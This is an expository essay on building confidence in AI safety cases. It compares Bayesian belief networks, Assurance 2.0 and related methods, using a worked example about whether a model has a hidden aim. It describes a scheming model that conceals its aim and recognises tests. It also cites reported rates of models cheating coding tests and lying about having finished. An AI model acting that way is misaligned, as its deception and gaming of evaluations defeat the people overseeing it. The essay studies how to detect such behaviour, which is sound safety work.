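# Combining non-statistical evidence in AI safety cases: Bayesian belief networks and coherence-based confidence

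## Why some safety claims rest on evidence that cannot be counted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Car makers and health services have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their policies for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An engineer who writes a safety case for a relay can usually count failures, but much of the evidence about a frontier model consists of single items, such as one reading of its internal states or one review of how its developer trained it. Researchers disagree about how to combine such items into a justified degree of confidence, mainly because they disagree about whether anyone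 can supply the probabilities that the standard method requires.

The parts of a safety case have fairly settled names. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme in which a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is an artefact that establishes some fact, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope within which the case holds and the objective it must meet. Its sample objective is that the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 10⁻⁷ per year.

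Whether a fact is evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support and on what else the reader believes. *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock may be evidence that it broke the window or that it scratched the floor, but it supports the first conclusion only for someone who believes it was not already lying there. Similarly, a passed honesty test supports the claim that a model is honest only for a reader who believes the model would have behaved differently if it were dishonest.

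Confidence in a claim is the degree of belief that the claim deserves, and its most natural form is a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take this definition from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They distinguish confidence from any probability stated within the claim. For example, a forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow, and whose past forecasts of sun were right 19 times out of 20, is 95% confident in the forecast. Confidence that a frontier model has no hidden aims can't be calculated this way, because nobody has a record of past claims of that kind showing which were correct.

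### What a count of trials can establish

If a system fails on each demand with probability 1 in 1,000, it gets through n independent trials without failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995. A system with that failure rate or higher would have less than a 5% chance of a run that long without failure, so an engineer who observes one can claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) rounds the number to 3,000 and gives the general rule that supporting a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ takes about 3 × 10ˣ failure-free trials at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%. By the same rule, the sample objective of 10⁻⁷ per year would take some 30 million failure-free years to support at 95% confidence.

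Statistical testing is practical when the reliability target is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear utility that offered to show its regulator statistically that its reactor shutdown software failed less than once in 1,000 demands. The plan required 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, although 4,603 would have been enough for 99% confidence. Under one of the paper's rules, if the software failed on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version would have to pass a longer test of 5,635 demands in a row.

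The resulting "99%" has two readings. On the frequentist reading, it describes the procedure: 99% of the bounds that engineers might compute this way lie above the true failure rate. On the Bayesian reading, it is a probability about this system's failure rate, and it depends on what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Wright show that if the assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally credible, the Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 demands and the frequentist one 4,603. The choice of reading therefore hardly affects the reactor test, but it matters much more when the evidence consists of three or four dissimilar items.

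The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real use, are independent, and have a constant chance of failure, and if observers notice every failure. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. Engineers call that set of probabilities the operational profile, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that correct testing must match it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) adds that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can show that the change is harmless, and that the result applies only to the version tested.

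Small differences between past and future use can ruin an inference from operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating history contains no instance of that combination, because nobody thought it relevant, and a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that the statistics did not predict. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure before breaking down on 29 February 2020. They doubt that such statistics suit software at all. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts them, but the aviation standard DO-178C does not.

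### Why the conditions fail for hidden aims

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues a hidden aim. A claim that a model is not scheming violates nearly every condition above, starting with the need for representative trials. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely place a model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. The trials they can run differ from the situations that matter, and the model may detect the difference. This resembles the maintenance-mode problem, except that the model may recognise the trigger while the tester does not.

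Counting failures also requires detecting them, but graders mark a model's answers as passes when it conceals its aim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) says that an apparent pass may even be evidence of deception. Independence is also doubtful, since 10,000 honest answers could all result from a single policy of behaving well under observation. The requirement that the system stay unchanged is the easiest to meet. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers sometimes update models outside the control of the firms that use them, but a developer can freeze one version and limit the claim to that version.

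Statisticians have relaxed some of these conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight test results when some classes of case are more or less common in testing than they are expected to be in use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem that assessors can use to check how much confidence remains if they doubt that the tests are independent. Neither method solves the present problem, because re-weighting cannot help with a class of situations that was never tested, and the theorem, which concerns failure-free runs, assumes that someone would have recognised a failure.

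A more basic obstacle is that "this model has no hidden aim" is a claim about one model. Estimating how often such a claim is true would require a population of comparable models and a reliable way to tell which ones have hidden aims. Navaie observes that alignment research lacks base-rate data, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions, so he treats aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight-hours only as an analogy.

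### The evidence in a frontier AI case

Much safety evidence can still be counted. Bowkis and colleagues quote developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These frequencies support claims about how often those models behave this way on similar tasks. Developers can also measure the success rate of a technique for refusing harmful requests, and Buhl and colleagues recommend that they keep tracking it after release. In all these examples, the failure is visible when it happens.

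Researchers rely on proxies to detect a hidden aim, and most proxies combine a part that can be counted with a part that cannot. An honesty test yields a pass rate, but it takes judgement to infer from that rate how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved. An internal probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through its network, for signs of something such as deception. Researchers can measure the probe's error rate on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They must then judge whether that error rate carries over to a model whose flaw, if it has one, arose by accident.

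Other evidence contains nothing to count. For example, a reviewer might check whether any part of a single training run would have rewarded deception. Feakins and colleagues want much more evidence of this kind. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test planes did not crash. Theoretical arguments, such as the argument that a certain way of training is unlikely to produce long-term aims, also provide no trials to count. Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families (empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based), and mainly the empirical and operational ones produce usable counts.

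Single-instance evidence is evidence about one system or event, with no set of comparable cases from which to calculate a frequency. It can be strong even on its own, as a training log showing explicit rewards for lying would be. But it is hard to state how strong it is, and to combine it with other evidence that, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, may share the same errors.

### A running example and the terms it needs

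An invented case will make the problem concrete. A developer wants to establish H, the claim that its model has no hidden aim. The rival claim, R, is that the model has one and conceals it under test. There are three items of evidence:

- E1: the model passed its honesty tests.
- E2: an internal probe finds no sign of deception.
- E3: a review of training finds nothing that would reward a hidden aim.

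Neither H nor R covers a model that has a hidden aim and conceals it badly. Such a model would probably have failed the honesty tests, and the illustrative figures below leave it out.

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A reviewer who considers 4 to 1 on H a fair bet has a subjective probability of 0.8 for H. If she holds that belief before seeing the evidence, 0.8 is her prior. The assessor in the reactor test also needed a prior, but after thousands of failure-free demands, a moderately different one would have changed the conclusion little. With only three items of evidence, the same difference in priors would matter more.

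A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Suppose the reviewer judges that the probe would find nothing in 90% of cases if H were true and in 30% if R were true. She writes P(E2 | H) = 0.9 and P(E2 | R) = 0.3. P(E2 | R), the chance of a clean probe result given a concealing model, is different from P(R | E2), the chance of a concealing model given a clean probe result.

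The likelihood ratio compares the two figures. It states how much more expected the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and here, with R standing in for "false", it is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds of H against R after E2 = odds before E2 × P(E2 | H) / P(E2 | R)

The reviewer's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 0.92. A colleague who starts at 0.5 and accepts the same likelihood ratio ends at 0.75. The honesty tests are weaker evidence. If a model without a hidden aim would pass them with probability 0.96 and a model concealing one would pass with probability 0.8, the ratio is only 1.2. Navaie's warning corresponds to a ratio below 1. If the concealing model were careful enough to pass with probability 0.99, a pass would slightly lower the probability of H.

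To combine E1 and E2 by multiplying their ratios (1.2 × 3 = 3.6), the reviewer must assume conditional independence. Two items are conditionally independent given a claim if, supposing the claim is true, learning the first does not change the probability of the second. If the items are independent given R, the chance of both clean results is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. But perhaps every concealing model that gets past the probe also passes the honesty tests. Then the chance of both is 0.3, and the combined ratio falls to about 2.9, even if the items remain independent given H.

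The 0.9, the 0.3 and the assumption of independence are not based on counts, so someone has to supply them. There are three positions on how to deal with this. Advocates of Bayesian belief networks would draw the claims and evidence as a graph, ask experts for a probability for each node under every combination of its parents' states, and compute the confidence in H. Those who take a middle position keep probability as the measure of confidence but ask experts for fewer numbers, sometimes only for a judgement of how strongly each item favours H over R. Advocates of explanatory coherence ask for no conditional probabilities, and accept H to the degree that it fits E1, E2, E3 and other accepted claims better than R does, mainly by explaining them.

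## The case for Bayesian belief networks

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as the reviewer did for E1 and E2, is the simplest use of a Bayesian belief network. In general, the network is a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node represents an uncertain variable with a list of possible states, such as whether a model has a hidden aim. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a "parent" of B, and the modeller must specify the probability of each state of B given each state of A. These probabilities make up B's conditional probability table. A node with several parents needs probabilities for every combination of their states, and a node with no parents needs only a prior.

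The formal definition that Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) give in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* adds that every node has finitely many states and that the arrows never form a loop. The joint probability, meaning the probability that all the nodes are in some particular set of states, is then the product of one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

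A Bayesian belief network works because of the arrows that the modeller leaves out. *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995) explains that an arrow means only that knowing the state of one node changes what one should expect of the other, whether or not one causes the other. A modeller who leaves out an arrow makes the stronger claim that the two nodes are conditionally independent given the states of certain others.

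### The running example as a network

The network for the invented model has one node for the hidden aim, with an arrow from it to each of the three items of evidence. That node has two states, so R must now stand for "not-H" and cover every model with a hidden aim, including those that conceal it badly. The prior for H is 0.8, and the tables hold a new set of illustrative figures:

| Evidence | Probability if H | Probability if R | Likelihood ratio |
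|---|---|---|---|
| E1, honesty tests passed | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 |
| E2, probe finds nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| E3, training review finds nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The probability that H is true and all three results are clean is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.547. For R it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.024. These are the only two possibilities given three clean results, so the probability of H is now 0.547 / 0.571 = 0.958. The likelihood ratios give the same answer, since their product of 5.7 turns odds of 4:1 into 22.8:1. A colleague who starts from a prior of 0.5 ends at 0.851.

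The calculation so far could be done by hand. The network becomes more useful when evidence arrives piecemeal, because an observation at one node changes the probabilities at every node connected to it. Before any results come in, the probability of a clean probe reading is 0.82. A pass on the honesty tests raises the probability of H to 0.864 and that of a clean probe reading to 0.845. If the probe then raises an alarm and the training review is clean, the probability of H drops to 0.72.

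A network can also represent competing explanations. Suppose the probe has a 0.1 probability of being faulty, whether or not the model has a hidden aim. The alarm node now has two parents and needs four probabilities. Say that a sound probe raises an alarm in 2% of cases without a hidden aim and 46% of cases with one, and that a faulty probe does so in 82% and 86%. These figures average out to the 10% and 50% implied by the first table. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden aim from 0.2 to 0.56. If an engineer then finds that the probe was faulty, the probability falls to 0.21, because the fault largely accounts for the alarm. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The two explanations are independent before the alarm, but after it, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

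### How many numbers a network needs

A node with two states and n two-state parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. The three-item network needs seven probabilities, a prior and two for each item. Without the network's independence assumptions, the reviewer would have to supply 15. But a node with ten parents needs 1,024 probabilities, more than any expert can judge separately.

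The direction of the arrows therefore matters. In the running example they run from the claim to the evidence, and each item has a single parent. Many safety arguments run the other way, from a set of premises to a conclusion, so the conclusion has many parents. Its table must give the probability of the conclusion when some of the premises are false. According to Nešić and colleagues, people usually can't estimate those entries reliably. Careless values can leave belief in the conclusion high after a crucial premise has failed, a fault Graydon and Holloway found when they re-examined published methods. Nešić and colleagues avoid needing these entries by computing only a lower limit on belief in the conclusion.

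A more common economy is to replace the table with a formula. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use one called noisy-OR:

P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ)

Here xᵢ is the confidence that item i is sound, and vᵢ, the link strength, is how strongly item i would support the claim by itself if it were sound. The "leak" k is the confidence the claim would deserve without any of the items. Their example is an algorithm with two pieces of evidence for its correctness. The engineers are 90% confident in the test results but give them a link strength of only 17%, since no finite set of tests covers every state of the algorithm. They are 50% confident in an unchecked formal proof, which has a link strength of 100%. With no leak, confidence in the algorithm is 1 − 0.847 × 0.5, or about 0.58. Making the test results certain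 would raise it by less than 0.01, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would raise it to about 0.92, so the engineers should check the proof.

Noisy-OR needs n link strengths and a leak instead of 2ⁿ entries. For example, a reviewer who lists ten features of training, any of which might produce a hidden aim, would need 11 numbers rather than 1,024. The formula assumes that each item has its own chance of establishing the claim and that no item makes another stronger or weaker. It therefore can't represent two features that are harmless separately but dangerous together, because two link strengths near zero still give a probability near zero when both features are present. A companion formula, noisy-AND, is used when all the premises are necessary, such as that the engineers have identified every hazard and that they have mitigated each one.

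### Eliciting expert beliefs in the 1990s

Delic and colleagues wrote their report for SHIP, a European project on design faults in hazardous industrial processes. They observed that safety assessors combine inconclusive evidence from test results, records of the development process and knowledge of the developers, using "engineering judgement" that nobody else can inspect. A belief network would let assessors write their reasoning down. One of the report's introductory examples shows how unaided judgement can go wrong. A certain bug occurs in 3% of software modules. A test detects it in 87% of the modules that have it and raises a false alarm in 1% of those that don't. When the test raises an alarm, the bug is present in about 73% of cases, but people often expect 87%, which is the probability of an alarm given the bug.

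The same report proposes checking a prior by showing the expert what it implies. An expert who considers six failure rates, from zero to 1 in 100 demands, equally likely must also accept a 59% chance that the software will survive 5,000 tests. An expert who gives perfect software a 70% probability, and spreads the rest over the other five rates, must accept a chance of about 88%. If the implied figure looks absurd to her, she has a reason to revise the prior before testing begins.

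In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1997), Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues describe a larger trial in the nuclear industry. They worked with an independent safety assessor, a specialist who advises the regulator on whether to license a system. They modelled only the early stages of development, up to the document that specifies the computer system. The network had nodes for factors such as the quality of the requirements, the competence of the designers and commercial pressure. Its output was the adequacy of the specification, on a scale from "awful" to "wonderful".

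Most of the tables were small enough for the assessor to fill in directly, but the one for the performance of the design process needed 324 entries, 216 of them independent, because its node had three states and five parents. The team tried several shortcuts. The assessor could rank the parents by importance and fix the least important ones while working through the others, or give figures for the best and worst cases and interpolate between them. For many nodes, the assessor started with frequencies from earlier safety assessments and then corrected them for the oddities of a small sample. Fenton and colleagues report that the work was still hard. Experts feel uneasy about stating uncertainty as probabilities, the size of the tables strains their concentration, and the way an analyst asks the questions is known to affect the quality of the answers.

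Under one set of assumptions, the unfinished network gave a 36% probability that the specification was "awful" or "unsatisfactory". A poor report on the manufacturer's own checks raised this to 61%, while a good report lowered it only to 25%. The difference makes sense because the assessor expected manufacturers to present reports that looked good.

The large table was complete a year later. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes how the expert ranked the five parents, fixed the two least important in their most favourable states, and filled in the remaining 27 columns. He then gave verbal rules for how the other two parents should affect the result. For example, scarce resources should do more damage when the problem is harder, and compliance with design guidelines should make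 no difference if the designers are very competent. The team turned the rules into a formula that shifted each column towards "unsatisfactory" by some fraction, and used it to obtain all 108 columns. The finished network had 28 variables, 15 of them observable. Littlewood and colleagues call it a first, unvalidated version. They found it useful for making the expert question his criteria, but thought several experts were unlikely to agree on such detailed tables.

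*Safety Arguments*, an undated web page describing the approach of a related European project, SERENE, calls belief networks the best and most mature quantitative formalism for combining diverse, uncertain information. The nuclear studies showed only that an expert could complete such a network with a great deal of help. They did not test whether its predictions were right.

### A network for testing evidence

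*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a smaller, more recent network for assessing how far a passed test supports the claim that software is correct. Engineers derive both the software and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, from one specification, so if the specification is wrong, both may be wrong. The network therefore has arrows from the specification to the software and to the oracle, and from those two to the test result.

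The figures are invented, as the report says openly. The specification is correct with probability 99%. The software is correct with probability 99% if the specification is, and 50% if not. A correct oracle always passes correct software and passes incorrect software 5% of the time. A bad oracle passes correct software only half the time. A further node records whether the specification is "testable", meaning that tests derived from it are likely to show whether it is correct. With a correct specification, the oracle is correct with probability 99% if testability is high and 70% if it is low. Bloomfield and Rushby entered all this into Hugin, a commercial program for belief networks, and compared the results with and without a requirement that testability be high:

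| Quantity | No requirement | Testability must be high |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Software is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Software is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Passing the tests raises the probability that the software is correct only from 98.5%, the prior implied by the tables, to 99.49%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3, and software that fails its tests is still more likely to be correct than not. The network shows that the weakness is in the oracle, whose correctness was an assumption in the original safety argument. Requiring a testable specification raises the likelihood ratio to about 7.5.

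One of the published tables does not match these results. It gives 30% as the probability that incorrect software passes when the oracle is bad, but with that entry incorrect software would pass 13.7% of the time overall, not 33.07%. The published figures follow if the entry is 85.7%. That is 30 divided by 35, so someone may have entered 30 and 5 for pass and failure, and the program rescaled them to add up to 1. Fenton and colleagues had warned in 1997 that Hugin can do this, and that it may hide an error the expert would want to correct. The mistake has little effect on the conclusion, because requiring high testability still cuts the rate at which incorrect software passes, from 13.7% to 7.6%, when the printed entry is used. Any reader with the printed tables can repeat the calculation and find the mistake, which is an advantage of the method.

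### Why use probability, and why a network

The philosophical case for making degrees of belief obey the rules of probability rests largely on the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", and the statistician Bruno de Finetti also developed it. The argument treats a degree of belief as the price a person would pay for a bet. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she spends $1.02 to get back $1.

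The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), his version aims to show that a person should plan to respond to new evidence by conditioning on it, as a belief network does. A reviewer who accepts the prior of 0.8 and the three likelihood ratios, but plans to settle at 0.9 after three clean results, could be offered a series of bets that she would accept one at a time but that together would be certain to lose her money.

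Philosophers still dispute what Ramsey meant to show and whether any version of the argument succeeds. Even if one does, it shows only that a person's probabilities should be consistent. A reviewer who starts with a probability of 0.01 for H is as safe from a sure loss to the bookmaker as one who starts with 0.99. The argument also assumes that the reviewer has a definite price for every bet, which a sceptic about hidden aims denies. Because it constrains only how existing probabilities fit together, the argument supports the arithmetic of a network much better than the entries in its tables.

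The practical reasons carry more weight with engineers. To build a network, an author must state every assumption about what depends on what. Fenton et al. count this among the main benefits because colleagues can then challenge the assumptions one by one. According to Delic et al., a network can be used as a proof of the safety claim, but this requires evidence for every probability table and is seldom possible. It can also be used to criticize the claim. The expert looks for any plausible set of tables that would yield her conclusion, and if she can't find one, the conclusion may be wrong.

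Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter by changing the inputs and measuring how far the output moves. In the running example, the posterior for H would fall from 0.958 to 0.935 if the honesty tests alone were worthless (a likelihood ratio of 1), to 0.927 if the probe alone were, and to 0.919 if the training review alone were. Lowering the prior to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.851, so the reviewer would do better to defend her prior than to strengthen any one item of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues automated a similar search on a sample safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program flagged that a fictional engineer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. It then found that she had approved nearly all the verification reports, and that doubting her approvals would cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

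Finally, a network produces a number, which a developer can compare with a threshold when deciding whether to release a model. Words work less well when people interpret them differently, as officials did with the phrase "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion, an example Bloomfield and Rushby cite. As a counterexample, they cite the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious but unquantified doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

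### The objection that the numbers are invented

Delic and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that engineering judgement means "they are just going to make up numbers". Advocates of networks accept that many of the numbers are judgements, but argue that an assessor who approves a system has already weighed the evidence somehow, and that not writing the weights down only protects them from criticism. Delic and colleagues also argue that needing a prior is a strength. Classical statistics gives the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, but the assessor wants the probability of the claim given the evidence, which cannot be calculated without a prior.

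They also say that the exact values matter less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe their own figures as "plucked from the air", say that an analyst learns from the relationships among the values. Littlewood and colleagues concede that an expert's figure is usually one of a range she would find equally acceptable, and recommend checking whether the conclusion holds across the whole range. Hobbs and colleagues treat confidence levels as starting points to vary, and compare ratios of confidence instead of trusting absolute values. This also answers the complaint about spurious precision, where a program turns "about 80%" and "about 70%" into a result with seven decimal places.

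This is a good defence where the ranges are narrow or the question is comparative. The advice to check the oracle stayed the same despite a wrong entry in a table. The defence is weaker when someone needs the number itself. Suppose the reviewer of the invented model admits that a model with a hidden aim might pass the honesty tests with a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, show a clean probe reading with a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, and have a clean training review with a probability of 0.4 to 0.7. If her prior for H could also be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, the posterior lies anywhere from 0.58 to 0.96. The nuclear assessor could narrow such ranges by examining earlier systems, but there is no comparable record of models known to have had hidden aims.

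Some advocates also limit where they would use a network. Littlewood and colleagues worried about "tunnel vision", in which experts who have spent weeks on a network overlook evidence that it has no node for. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler calculations by default and reserve networks for steps of an argument whose premises depend on one another in complicated ways.

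## The case for probability without a full network

Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a probability but largely avoid conditional probability tables. They keep networks for exceptional steps because a safety argument does not record how its premises depend on one another, so building each network takes a "creative act" by someone who understands the system. Everywhere else, they ask for a probability for each item of evidence, each assumption and each condition attached to a step, and use simple arithmetic to carry these up to the top claim. This is enough because assessors using Assurance 2.0 must settle whether the argument works before they calculate anything, so they do not need the probabilities for that judgment.

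### Logic first, numbers last

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat a safety argument as an informal proof. At every step, the subclaims must together entail the claim above them. If they only suggest it, either the step is fallacious or a premise is missing. The missing premise usually belongs in a "side-claim", which states the conditions under which the step holds. For example, if a developer argues that a system is safe because it is safe against every listed hazard, the argument needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

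Evidence enters the argument first through a "measured" claim about what the evidence is, and then through a "useful" claim about what it means. For E2, the measured claim is that the probe's readings stayed below the alarm level on certain prompts, and the useful claim is that the model was not being deceptive. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two with bullet holes in American warplanes. Returning planes had 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. The count covered only planes that had returned, so it showed that planes could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, not that the fuselage needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A reviewer of E1 would face the same problem if the developer had discarded every earlier version of the model that failed the honesty tests, because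 the surviving version might be the one that is best at concealing dishonesty.

Assessors also search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which give reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. "The model can detect when it is being tested" is a defeater of the last kind for E1. Until assessors rebut it, the claim that rests on E1 and every claim above it, up to H, count as unsupported. H could still be true, since a true claim can have a bad argument.

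The developer can refute a defeater with a counterargument, or change the system or the safety case so that the defeater no longer applies. If the risk is negligible, the developer can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Small doubts can add up, so assessors must also track how many there are. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten undecided warnings from a code-checking program might be tolerable but a hundred would not be. The process ends when the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change their decision, a standard Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

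Their accounts vary on whether the search for defeaters comes before or after the final check of the logic, but the numbers always come last. This order is the core of their reply to Graydon and Holloway's criticisms of quantified confidence. It also makes it very hard for a claim like H to reach the numerical step. If nobody can refute the suggestion that the model recognises tests, or call the risk negligible, the assessors never calculate a probability.

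### Weighing each item of evidence

A high probability for a claim does not show that the evidence for it is any good. A reviewer who starts at 0.8 for H and reads a worthless report will still be at 0.8 afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which say how strongly evidence supports a claim, to decide whether an item deserves a place in the argument. They highlight one that the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime code-breaking:

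Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. With base-10 logarithms and the network's illustrative figures, the honesty tests score 0.20, the probe 0.26 and the training review 0.30. If the items are conditionally independent, the scores can be added, giving 0.76. Adding 0.60, the logarithm of the 4:1 prior odds, gives 1.36, which corresponds to odds of 22.8:1, the same as in the network.

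Good's measure also separates a disagreement about evidence from a disagreement about priors. An alternative measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior probability to the prior. It gives the clean probe reading a score of 0.04 for a reviewer with a prior of 0.8 and 0.11 for one with a prior of 0.5. Good's measure gives the reading 0.26 in both cases, so the two reviewers can agree on how strong the evidence from the probe is before they discuss how suspicious to be of the model.

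Experts can express their judgements in words instead of figures. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale that gives each term a standard number: certain (1.0), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). A reviewer who would be "confident" of a clean probe reading if H were true, and "neutral" about one if R were true, has in effect supplied the 0.9 and 0.5 used for E2. Assessors can also check their judgements for consistency, because Keynes's measure has a second form that uses the probability of the evidence instead of the probability of the claim. If the two forms give different results, the judgements are inconsistent.

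Psychologists have long argued that people handle probabilities badly. In a well-known experiment, subjects read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more recent interpretation, that people are judging how well the description supports each statement. The description does support the feminist part, so on this reading people may be better at weighing evidence than at estimating probabilities. They warn, however, that an assessor needs support for every part of a compound claim. For example, honesty tests give good support to "the model answers honestly under test and has no hidden aim", but mostly to the first half.

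When Barrett and colleagues tried to use the method, they noticed that it does not specify how experts should arrive at the probabilities or what score evidence must exceed to be strong enough. They suppose that both depend on the system and on what is at stake.

### Combining claims that must all be true

Suppose the training review's conclusion that nothing in training rewarded a hidden aim requires three subclaims to be true: the training logs are complete, the reviewers can recognise such a reward, and the logged run is the one that produced this model. The reviewer's confidence in these subclaims, again as an illustration, is 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9.

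If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all three are true is their product:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77

They may well be dependent. A careless developer might both lose logs and mislabel models. Bloomfield and Rushby originally defended the product on the ground that an assessor judges each subclaim in the context of a sound argument, and so already assumes that the others are true. For anyone who doubts this, they offered a more cautious calculation. The doubt in each subclaim is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the doubt in the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of these doubts:

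1 − (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.75

Mathematicians call this the Fréchet lower bound. It describes the worst case, in which the three kinds of failure never coincide, so the chance of at least one failure is as high as possible. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. Here the bound is only 0.02 below the product, and the gap shrinks as confidence in the subclaims rises.

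Both calculations work poorly for large arguments. If an argument rests on 100 items, each with a confidence of 0.99, the product gives 0.37 and the sum of doubts gives zero. The result depends only on the numbers at the bottom of the argument, not on its shape. Worse, deleting a branch raises the result, so a thorough safety case scores lower than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged these oddities in 2024 and relied on assessors to adjust the figures by hand. In a note added in August 2025, they stopped recommending either calculation for general use.

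### Rules for different kinds of support

Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement, published in December 2025, starts from the observation that an argument can have several subclaims for different reasons. Logically, they are all alike, since every one must be true. But confidence should depend on what each subclaim contributes. Bloomfield and Rushby picture the possible concerns about the main claim as an area, and the subclaims eliminate parts of it.

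Diverse subclaims address the same concerns by different means. In one example, a team is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the rule for combining them multiplies the doubts (0.05 × 0.1) instead of the confidences. Both methods miss a problem in 0.5% of cases, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

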